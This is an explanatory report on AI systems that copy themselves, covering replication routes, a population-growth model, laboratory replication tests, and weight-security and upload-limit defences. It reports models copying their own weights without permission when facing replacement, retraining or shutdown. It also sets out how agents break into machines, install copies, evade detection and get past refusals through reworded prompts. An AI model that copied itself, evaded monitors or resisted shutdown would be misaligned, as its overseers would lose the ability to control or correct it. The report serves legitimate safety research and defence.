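# Keeping AI systems from reproducing themselves: what containment would require and how long it might last

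## What does it mean for an AI system to reproduce?

An AI system reproduces when it gives rise to another working system that keeps its distinctive traits. Most such copying is routine. AI companies run many copies of the same model at once and can switch off any of them. The worry is about a rogue population, meaning copies of an AI system that run and multiply outside any responsible person's control. Its members could do damage without being brilliant. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues warned that large numbers of copies could scale up low-tech crimes such as ransomware and blackmail, and that it would be hard to put bounds on what such a system might do. Containment is whatever people do to prevent, shrink or eliminate a rogue population.

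### What a copy contains

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is defined by its weights, a file of learned numbers. Whoever has that file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download. Running a model also takes a separate program that loads the weights onto graphics processors (GPUs) and generates text from them. An agent is a model connected to further software, called a harness or scaffolding, that lets it act over many steps by carrying out the commands it writes and feeding back the results. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, treat a full copy as the weights, the software that runs them, the harness and the prompt.

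Two agents can run on the same model and behave differently because each has its own agent files, short texts that hold its instructions, memory and a description of its personality. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, puts these at about 50 kilobytes for an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. A model's weights are much larger. The file that Air and colleagues worked with, for a model of 122 billion parameters (the learned numbers), was about 119 gigabytes. A model of 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills a terabyte, some 20 million times the size of the agent files. A slow home connection of 10 megabits a second can upload a megabyte of text in about a second but would need roughly nine days to upload the terabyte.

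It is less obvious which of these layers is "the AI". In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to repair a home internet connection, and ask whether the household now has one agent or eighteen. They doubt that counting models, running instances or single threads of conversation gives a dependable answer, because an AI's goals do not reliably attach to any of them. This is a serious problem for a court that must decide who did what, but a simpler convention is enough for measuring growth. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count active AI systems that can help to add further ones. By that rule, a weights file on an idle disk is not counted, moving a system to another machine does not change the count, and a controller and its subagents count as one system if they act as one.

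### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines might reproduce is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler discussed it in 1863 in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, and again in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In the novel's chapter "The Book of the Machines", a fictional writer calls the machines' lack of a reproductive system "only apparent" and wants people to check the machines' progress while they still can. In the next chapter, "The Machines—Continued", he argues that people are part of the machines' reproductive system because they build the machines. He compares them to the bumblebee, which red clover needs to reproduce; nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system, because the bee is part of it. He accepts that a thimble never made a thimble, but replies that a butterfly's egg does not yield a butterfly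 straight away either, and that each part of a steam engine has its own "breeders" among other machines.

One weakness of the comparison is that people can decide to stop building a machine, but a bee cannot decide to give up clover. Butler's author replies that anyone who stops will fall behind competitors who continue. This reply supports the argument more than the clover comparison does, because it gives a reason to doubt that people would choose to stop.

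In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, explains his design. The machine carries its description on a tape. A building unit reads the tape as instructions and constructs the new machine, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. Because the tape is copied separately, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would in turn have to contain another, without end. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes an early version in which a machine floats on a lake full of loose parts. It assembles the machine that its tape describes, then copies the description onto a second tape and attaches that to the new machine. Offspring can inherit a change to the tape, so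 machines of this kind can evolve.

The files of an AI system do both of the tape's jobs. A computer runs them, and it can also copy them without interpreting them, so the copying itself takes no insight, however capable the model is. Von Neumann's machine had to build its own body, while an AI system can move into computers that people have already built. His design left out fuel and energy, but a running model needs electricity, hardware and usually money.

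Those practical needs are at the centre of the definition that the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, now the independent testing organisation METR, proposed in 2023. Kinniment and colleagues called a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
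- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy fails and adopt another.

The team deliberately left escape from the developer off the list because someone might leak or steal the weights, and the danger would then depend on what the system could do outside the developer's control. Requiring the system to adapt is sensible too. Hosting companies close accounts and software changes, so a system that could only repeat one fixed procedure would probably not spread for long.

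### Four routes

Later definitions are narrower. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses "self-replication" only for an agent that deploys a complete replica of itself, including weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. An agent that copied only its text files and went on renting its model from a provider would not qualify. That exclusion is hard to justify, since the result is still a second working agent on another machine. A more useful definition would cover any AI system that sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help, and would then distinguish cases where the weights are copied from cases where they are not.

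| Route | What travels | Size | What the new system depends on | How faithful it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Weights, the software that runs them, harness, prompt | About 119 GB for 122 billion parameters; about 1 TB for 500 billion | GPUs, disk space, electricity | Same model, though settings can differ |
| Copying agent files | Instructions, memory, personality | About 50 KB; perhaps 1 MB with history | A host, a model provider, money | Same text at first; the files drift and the model behind them can change |
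| Spread of a persona by people | A prompt | Short enough to paste into a chat | People willing to pass it on, and chatbots that respond to it | Loose |
| Successor systems | Traits or aims, by way of data, code or design choices | No fixed size | Developers and their training budgets | Partial and hard to trace |

Air and colleagues got open-weight models to copy their own weights onto deliberately vulnerable test machines. They point out that such a copy has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete, so no model provider can cut it off. The receiving machine must have GPUs with enough memory, however, and only a small fraction of internet-facing servers do. Because the weights arrive unchanged, the new system has the same underlying abilities as the old one, although the replicas in these tests differed in their start-up scripts and configuration. In some runs the agent noticed,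 unprompted, that its weights were publicly available and downloaded them instead of sending its own file.

Copying agent files is far easier, because the model stays on the provider's computers and the agent calls it over the internet. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example. A user asks her OpenClaw agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her account to rent a server, installs the framework there and copies over its files, so that two agents with the same personality are running. The essay credits RepliBench, a 2025 test suite from the UK AI Security Institute, with the earliest description of this threat.

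The copy is small, but it depends on outside services, and a hosting company, a model provider or a payment service can each interrupt it. It may get around a provider by switching to a different model, but a different set of weights would then process the same instructions, and the copy may not behave as before. The files also change in ordinary use, because an agent adds to its memory and can rewrite its own description. Some of those changes may happen to help it spread, and copies that carry them will then become more common.

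Crawley and Tanaka note that a population can also gain members by recruiting AI systems that are already running. They cite the incident in which OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on a message board and coordinated attacks on outside systems. Recruitment most resembles copying agent files, because text passes from one machine to another without needing a person to carry it.

A persona is a recognisable character that a model plays and that a prompt can call up again elsewhere. Personas spread when people share these prompts. A user who is taken with a character posts a seed, which is a prompt written to call up that kind of character in someone else's chatbot, and another user pastes it in. The so-called spiral personas spread in roughly this way. This copies no model weights, and the second user may be using another company's model, so the new character will probably resemble the original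 only loosely.

A successor system is a new AI system, built by people or with AI help, that carries over traits or aims of an earlier one. The two may share no files. The older system might have written some of the newer one's training text, contributed code, or pleased its users so much that the company set out to keep its manner. This is almost exactly the case Butler described, in which people help machines reproduce as bees help clover, and the offspring differ from the parent. Kinniment and colleagues allowed for a version with less human involvement, in which escaped copies use their resources to train more advanced successors. Succession is the slowest and most expensive route to reproduction, and the hardest to recognise, because developers replace old models with new ones all the time.

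One route can lead to another. An agent that starts out on a rented model might later move to an open-weight model on hardware that it controls. It is still useful to distinguish the routes, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. A provider can stop an agent that rents its model by closing the account, but this does not affect a self-contained copy. Similarly, even the best security for a weights file will not keep anyone from pasting a seed.

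These forms of reproduction also differ in what they require of the AI system. Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. Both matter when a system copies its own weights or files. A persona or a successor system can spread without the AI system trying to spread it, if enough people like it.

### Growth, decline and the aims of containment

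One successful copy does not make a lasting population. Epidemiologists describe spread by the reproduction number, R, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies it to AI agents as the average number of others that one infected agent goes on to infect. For copies, R is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before its removal. Above 1 the population grows, and below 1 it dies out. Starting from 100 copies and counting by generations:

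- R = 1.6: 100, 160, 256, 410, and about 11,000 after ten generations.
- R = 0.8: 100, 80, 64, 51, and about 11 after ten generations.

The model in *Ecology of AI Agents* makes it possible to see what R consists of. Suppose that N systems each keep trying, independently, to add others. Let τ be the time one attempt takes, q the chance that it succeeds, κ the average number of systems that a success adds, and μ the share of existing systems that drop out during one attempt, whether through detection, shutdown or an exhausted budget. Then

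τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

and the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. A system lasts for 1/μ attempts on average, so R = κq/μ. If a success adds two systems, one attempt in ten succeeds and a quarter of the systems drop out in the meantime, R is 2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8. Should the systems get better at it and succeed one time in five, R rises to 1.6. Defenders could bring it back to 0.8 by removing copies twice as fast.

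R need not stay constant as a population grows. Crawley and Tanaka show that if systems collaborate, and larger groups succeed more often, a small population can die out while a large population of the same systems grows. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect. The result comes from a toy theory, not a forecast. The theory assumes that computers and credentials do not run short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, both of which favour growth.

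Containment can aim at prevention, suppression or eradication. Prevention succeeds if no uncontrolled copy ever starts to run. Suppression accepts that some will, but keeps R below 1 so that every outbreak shrinks. It works only as long as defenders keep up their efforts. Eradication means disabling every copy. It demands the most, because a system that spreads by itself has no single point at which defenders can stop it. If they miss one copy and R is still above 1, the population can grow back.

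Even if defenders shut down every rogue copy of an open-weight model, anyone who had downloaded the weights could start another. Because the weights can no longer be secured, preventing such a model from reproducing has to mean keeping uncontrolled copies off the computers they would need to run.

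## How well can AI systems copy themselves without human help?

In laboratory tests, current AI systems can set up working copies of themselves on other computers, and the strongest models usually finish the copying once they control the target machine. Spreading from one defended computer to the next, with nobody choosing the targets, is harder, and researchers have only partly tested it. Since 2024 they have brought their tests closer to this task by giving the systems less help. The first systems to succeed already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. Later ones had to break in, and the most recent had to cope with cheap household devices.

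### Copying with access already granted

The first reports came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. According to *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, an article on the Czech technology site Živě.cz, the researchers gave two open-weight models a Linux command line and a short instruction to replicate. Each system had to identify its own files, copy and adapt them, and start a second instance. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, in 90%. One system mistakenly shut itself down by restarting the computer, which it had assessed as faulty.

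The Fudan team followed this in March 2025 with a broader test, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The team connected 32 models to the same harness and gave each one ten trials. Eleven models succeeded at least once. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original, had the same functions and answered queries. The team therefore chose open-weight models, whose copies do not depend on a company's server.

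The agent had to get through the target's login, transfer the code and weights, start the model, and start the agent software that used it. The target had only basic software, so the agent also had to find out what was missing. Success rose with model size, from 1 of 10 trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to 7 of 10 for one with 123 billion.

These results looked surprising because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and reported that those models could complete few of the key sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues note that the companies had published too little about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the tests. The Fudan harness made the model state what it understood, what it still lacked and what its next three steps would be. This may explain some of the gap, though the tasks also differed. A low score shows only that a model failed with the harness used in that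 test.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a benchmark that covers more of what a system would need outside a laboratory. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and persisting there for long periods. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that the models could already do many parts of the process and were improving rapidly. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, when a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. They also report that scores on the Institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

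RepliBench tests the components of replication separately, but completing them all in sequence is harder than completing any one. If replication takes five steps and a failure at any step ends the attempt, a system that completes each step 70% of the time will succeed in 17% of attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed in 59%. Scores on separate tasks can therefore make a system look closer to replicating than it is, but moderate progress on each task can also produce a sudden rise in complete copies.

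### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026, adding a break-in at the start. Each run used two separate environments on a GPU server. One held the agent and the files it had to copy, and the other, the target, ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The agent received one prompt and worked without human help. The team tried 22 versions of the prompt and ran more than 1,000 experiments.

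The researchers recorded eight milestones. To break in, the agent had to find the application, obtain login details, log in to the machine and gain full administrative control. It then had to find the model files, transfer the weights, start the model on the target and get it to respond. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a query, whether or not that copy could make another.

The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT had no access to theirs, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, and a successful Claude run therefore produced a working Qwen system. Air and colleagues treat these runs as an estimate of what open-weight models will manage once they are as capable as Claude and GPT. That seems fair for the installation work, which would be much the same whichever model was being installed, but the runs do not show that Claude could obtain its own weights.

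| Model | Total runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
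| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused. That is the right choice for judging what a determined user could get a model to do, because the team could often get round a refusal by rewording the request. The last column better reflects how the models behaved across all the prompts the team tried. Refusals were erratic. For example, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third.

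The improvement in Claude is too large to be chance, even with only 36 runs per model. Two successes in 36 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 18%, and 29 in 36 with about 65% to 90%. Anthropic released the two models nine months apart.

Nearly all of that improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got an answer from the new model in two. Opus 4.5 also took control every time and transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but it then mostly failed to get the model working. Opus 4.6 failed in one run during the break-in and in six during the copying. The break-in was too easy to show much difference between these models, but installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine was hard for the first two and fairly routine for Opus 4.6.

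Qwen3.5-122B had more trouble with the break-in, taking control in 64% of the runs it did not refuse. It then had to start a second agent to do the copying, and half of the remaining runs failed at that step. Air and colleagues attribute the later failures mainly to agents running out of working memory and transfers timing out, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is generous, because keeping track of a long job is part of doing it. But their explanation does suggest that a better harness could raise the success rate without any change to the model.

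A working copy may still be unable to make another, so the team saved the target as the agent had left it and used it to attack a new one. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of non-refusing runs at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. This fall doesn't necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation, because their weights were the same and the targets had different flaws.

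The team also ran a continuous chain of copies on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and launched the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next did the same to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human involvement, and the last copy could have continued if the researchers had not stopped it.

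They had, however, set up each machine so that the next target appeared under the same name, so the agent never had to search for one. A single completed chain is also too little to establish a success rate. If the model succeeded at every stage 33% of the time, as it did against the first target, three successes in a row would occur about once in 27 attempts.

In 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, tested an AI-driven worm on a more varied network, which included Linux and Windows computers and internet-connected devices. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on flaws that their makers had chosen in advance, so defenders could stop them by fixing those flaws. The new worm worked out an attack for each target. It used some captured machines to run an open-weight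 model and others to spread further. It therefore did not need a powerful GPU in every machine it took over, which removes one of the main restrictions on the Palisade agents.

### Household devices and the forecast for 2026

In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers asked whether an AI system could replicate itself without data-centre hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied cheap internet-connected devices, which often have poor security. They tested how well these devices could run a model, whether small models could set themselves up on unfamiliar hardware, and whether any model could complete the full cycle of finding a device, breaking into it, installing a model and moving on to the next.

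*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton 2026) describes a hardware test that used 15 Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each. Together they ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 100-word paragraph in English would take between five and six minutes. A Czech news article, *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (volny.centrum.cz), reports that each box had between 1 and 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. A self-replicating model of this size would therefore have to take over a group of such boxes to make one more copy of itself.

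Smaller models are less demanding. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. According to volny.centrum.cz, it succeeded in 45% of attempts at first, but the rate rose to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next in a text file. Later copies could therefore do better without any change to their weights, much as von Neumann's machines could inherit a change to their tape. Set-up took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one, according to the same article.

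Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, and none could reliably complete the whole cycle. The researchers also ran a simplified test on eight Android devices, emulated in software, behind a firewall. Saxton notes that the researchers call the results an upper bound because the devices' debugging connection required no authentication, which made breaking in very easy. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the tests to complete the cycle, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

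However, it is doubtful whether GLM-5.2 reproduced itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic, the model stayed on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. If so, the trials show that GLM-5.2 can carry out the procedure, but not that the Llama models it installed could repeat it. The failures of other small models suggest that they could not.

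Zhou and Freeman's forecast depends on small models closing that gap. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, the researchers expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and write that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The forecast therefore implies that, within a year of that release, models small enough for cheap devices will have roughly the hacking ability that one of the world's best models had in February.

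The Palisade results make this more believable than it sounds. Qwen3.6-27B has fewer than 30 billion parameters, yet it equalled GPT-5.4's success rate in those tests. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control of the target in 81% of runs, compared with 36% for the previous version of the same size. But those models ran on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model that can install itself there may still fail on a television box. Even a model that matched GLM-5.2 in the simplified test would not have faced most of the difficulty of breaking into real devices.

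Coverage later in October added commentary but no direct test of the forecast. Saxton quotes the researchers' statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". He also tried a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights. He gave it a list of three devices, and it switched on a garage light that was not on the list. This single anecdote about a much smaller model has little bearing on Zhou and Freeman's claim, but it illustrates the kind of error that can ruin a long task. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) argues that the threat is less novel than it seems. The clearest confirmation of the forecast would be a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completing the eight-device test by the end of the year.

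Even if the forecast comes true, the resulting population might be weak at first. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to take days to double. According to volny.centrum.cz, they also estimated that a population the size of Kimwolf, a real botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that Cybernews puts at more than 1.8 million Android devices, could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined computing power of at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. This is far from the danger that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in September, when he suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" within a year. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), which reports his remark, also notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

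### Were the tests too easy?

The most common objection is that researchers planted the weaknesses that the agents then exploited. Air and colleagues largely accept this. Each of their targets had one simple flaw and none of the layers of protection that a real company would probably have. Each also stored login details for the whole machine where an intruder could find them, which the researchers say real web applications rarely do, and the prompt named the target. They reply that the paper is mainly about what happens after a break-in, and that other researchers have found open-weight models improving at hacking independently.

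This defends their claim well, but it limits what anyone can infer from the 81%. In the growth equation introduced earlier, q is the chance that an attempt to add a copy succeeds. Outside the laboratory, an attempt includes finding a suitable machine and breaking into it. Once Opus 4.6 controlled the target, it completed the copy in 29 of 35 runs, or 83%. If it could find and break into a suitable server in one attempt out of 100, its overall success rate would be about 0.8%, and a copy would need to survive long enough to make about 120 attempts to replace itself. The one in 100 is only an illustration, but the real rate matters most to the calculation, and the Palisade tests were not designed to measure it. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers with suitable GPUs that are reachable and vulnerable.

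AI systems can break into real machines as well as weak practice targets. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

The test machines were also undefended, but Air and colleagues argue that copies could spread before defenders noticed them. A copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to produce, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. Even at the 6% success rate in the third stage of their chain, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to replace itself, or roughly 8 to 17 hours, if it always had another equally vulnerable target.

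The attacker probably has the advantage, although defenders might notice a self-copying language model sooner than a quiet theft of data, because the model occupies an expensive GPU that someone else is paying for. They would still have to act quickly, since a day's delay could allow many more copies.

Defenders might also notice a transfer because the weights are so large. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers, network scanning and unusual GPU use are all detectable. But they argue that moving and running large models is normal in machine learning, and that their agents did not all transfer the files in the same way, so defenders could not rely on one signature. Their argument has some merit, because machines with enough GPU memory are often in places where people move models anyway. At a gigabit per second, the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B take about 16 minutes to transfer. A 9-billion-parameter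 model compressed to half a byte per parameter would be only about 4.5 gigabytes, so its transfer would be even easier to miss.

Replication could be much easier for an agent that copies only its agent files and calls a rented model. In Palisade's tests, Opus 4 took control of the target every time but almost always failed to install a copy of the Qwen weights. An agent that only had to install a small program could have skipped that step.

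The tests could also understate what systems can do. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and did not train any model for replication. Someone who wanted to build a self-spreading agent could design a harness for the task, train a model to replicate, and remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse. The published rates may therefore understate how often systems could copy themselves after a break-in, though they almost certainly overstate how often systems could complete the whole process against defended machines.

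### Whether a system would try

Nearly all these figures measure capability, because researchers had told the systems to replicate. In tests so far, the systems' tendency to replicate without being told to has depended heavily on the situation.

Air and colleagues summarise several experiments on self-replication. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their operators would replace them. In a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), more than half of the models attempted to replicate when they came under operational pressure and had access to a Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes runs software across many machines, and starting extra copies of a program is one of its ordinary uses. Some of those attempts may therefore have been a normal response to a heavy workload, although a system that copies itself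 without permission would be a problem whatever the reason.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found the largest effect. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its weights out of the company's systems in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This suggests that the model had no general tendency to escape but could acquire a strong one when given a reason. Pan and colleagues report something similar on a smaller scale. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to.

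These experiments put systems in situations that encourage copying, so their rates do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluations found no spontaneous attempts, which is reassuring on that point, but later systems may behave differently. Air and colleagues argue that training for long, independent tasks could create a motive for self-preservation, because an agent cannot finish its work if someone shuts it down. The argument is plausible and consistent with the Greenblatt result, but no one has shown that current systems have a lasting drive to replicate.

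A person who wants to release an AI worm would have little trouble getting a model to try to copy itself. The Palisade agents needed only a prompt, and when a model refused, different wording often worked. Deliberate release is therefore the more immediate danger, since it requires a capable system and one willing person. An unprompted escape requires a capable system that chooses to copy itself and, if it runs on a closed model, a way to take the model's weights or keep using the company's service.

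A low propensity to replicate also offers less protection as the number of systems grows. If one agent in a million tried to replicate in a given year, ten million agents would produce about ten attempts. Most might fail, but an agent that succeeded would pass on the instructions or memories that had led it to try, so its copies would be more likely than other agents to try again. The average behaviour of AI systems is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Measured replication ability has risen, yet Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped using it on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

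## What would keep AI systems from getting out in the first place?

A developer that keeps its model weights secret can make them hard to take by restricting which people and programs can access them and by limiting how much data leaves its servers. Leading developers have taken some of these measures, but Anthropic says none of them could yet defend against the best-equipped states. The measures do little to stop an agent that leaves its model behind and takes only its text files, and nothing to stop a model whose weights are already public.

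### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, provides the common measure of weight security. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers each level should stop.

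| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
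| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and costs rise steeply. From SL4 upwards, RAND calls for the critical protections to be in hardware, because it doesn't trust software or general-purpose machines to provide them at those levels. At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when it is using them to serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

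The exception for customers is large because a company earns money from a model by answering questions over the internet, so the machines that hold the weights need some route to the outside. Many of the experts put their hopes in confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is working on it, but the technique was not ready for this use in mid-2024. The experts disagreed about the top levels, with some thinking SL3 would hold against anyone and others doubting that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Given this disagreement, an SL4 rating would be an informed judgement about safety rather than a measurement of it.

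Developers do not usually publish a security rating, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's description of its own security is consistent with that. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic aims its protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not aim them at sophisticated insiders or at states that can string together previously unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

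Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for every developer whose systems can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic won't commit to this alone, because it expects that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, it considers automation of research on this scale plausible as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but its target date for a broad strengthening of security is 1 July 2027.

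A further problem with using these levels against self-replication is that RAND designed them with human thieves in mind, and an AI agent inside a company is more like an insider. It may already have login details, and the company may be running thousands of copies of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. RAND associates a large stock of unknown flaws with the state attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. A company at SL3 that runs such a model may therefore house a stronger potential attacker than its defences were built for.

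### Limits on outgoing data

Even an attacker who controls the servers has to move the weights somewhere else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a defence based on this in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* in February 2024. Weights are far larger than most files worth stealing, and the text that customers request is small. A company might therefore cap the total data leaving its servers at a level that allows normal business but would make stealing a whole model very slow. Roy Rinberg and his co-authors report that Anthropic has adopted such limits.

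Suppose the cap is 10 GB a day.

| What leaves | Size | Time under the cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 billion parameters, two bytes each | 1 TB | 100 days |
| The same model, one byte each | 500 GB | 50 days |
| The same model, half a byte each | 250 GB | 25 days |
| The 122-billion-parameter model in the Palisade tests | 119 GB | 12 days |
| 9 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4.5 GB | 11 hours |
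| Agent files | 50 KB | Under half a second |

Without a cap, a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry the full terabyte in about 13 minutes. Mandiant found that a typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, by which time the weights would be long gone. Under the cap, the company would still have 90 days to stop the transfer.

Compression shortens that time, sometimes with little loss of quality. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a version of the model stored at one byte per parameter instead of two, and reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks. Going down to half a byte usually reduces quality more, but a thief may accept a slightly worse model. Even then, the largest model in the table would take 25 days to copy out. The 122-billion-parameter model, already stored at about one byte per parameter, would take 12, barely longer than the typical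 detection time. The cap would have to fall further if developers learned to fit the same abilities into smaller models.

A cap also has to apply to the data centre as a whole. If each of 1,000 servers had its own allowance of 10 GB a day, an attacker who controlled them all could send out the terabyte in under two and a half hours. RAND asks for hardware limits at SL4, which matters because an attacker who has taken over the software could lift a limit set only in software.

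The company can't set the cap below the amount of data it has to send to its customers. A token of English text is about four bytes, so 10 GB is enough for about 2.5 billion tokens a day. A company that sold 100 billion tokens a day would need a cap of at least 400 GB, unless it compressed the text, and a thief who could use that whole allowance would have the terabyte in two and a half days. These figures are illustrative, but they help explain why RAND found its experts in "heated debate" about such limits. Some called the limits extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm legitimate use. Each side could be right about a different model, because an unreleased model with a few hundred users inside the company can run under a very low cap, while a popular commercial model cannot.

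A company that serves a popular model needs a way to tell real answers from weights disguised as answers. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the text leaving its servers comes from a particular set of weights. The company describes the purpose more broadly, as assurance that nobody has tampered with the output, but a reliable check would make disguised weights much easier to catch.

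None of this affects agent files. Fifty kilobytes is about 12,500 tokens, which a model might produce in one long piece of work. A cap low enough to block that much text would make the model useless. Preventing agent files from getting out requires controlling what an agent can connect to.

### Test environments

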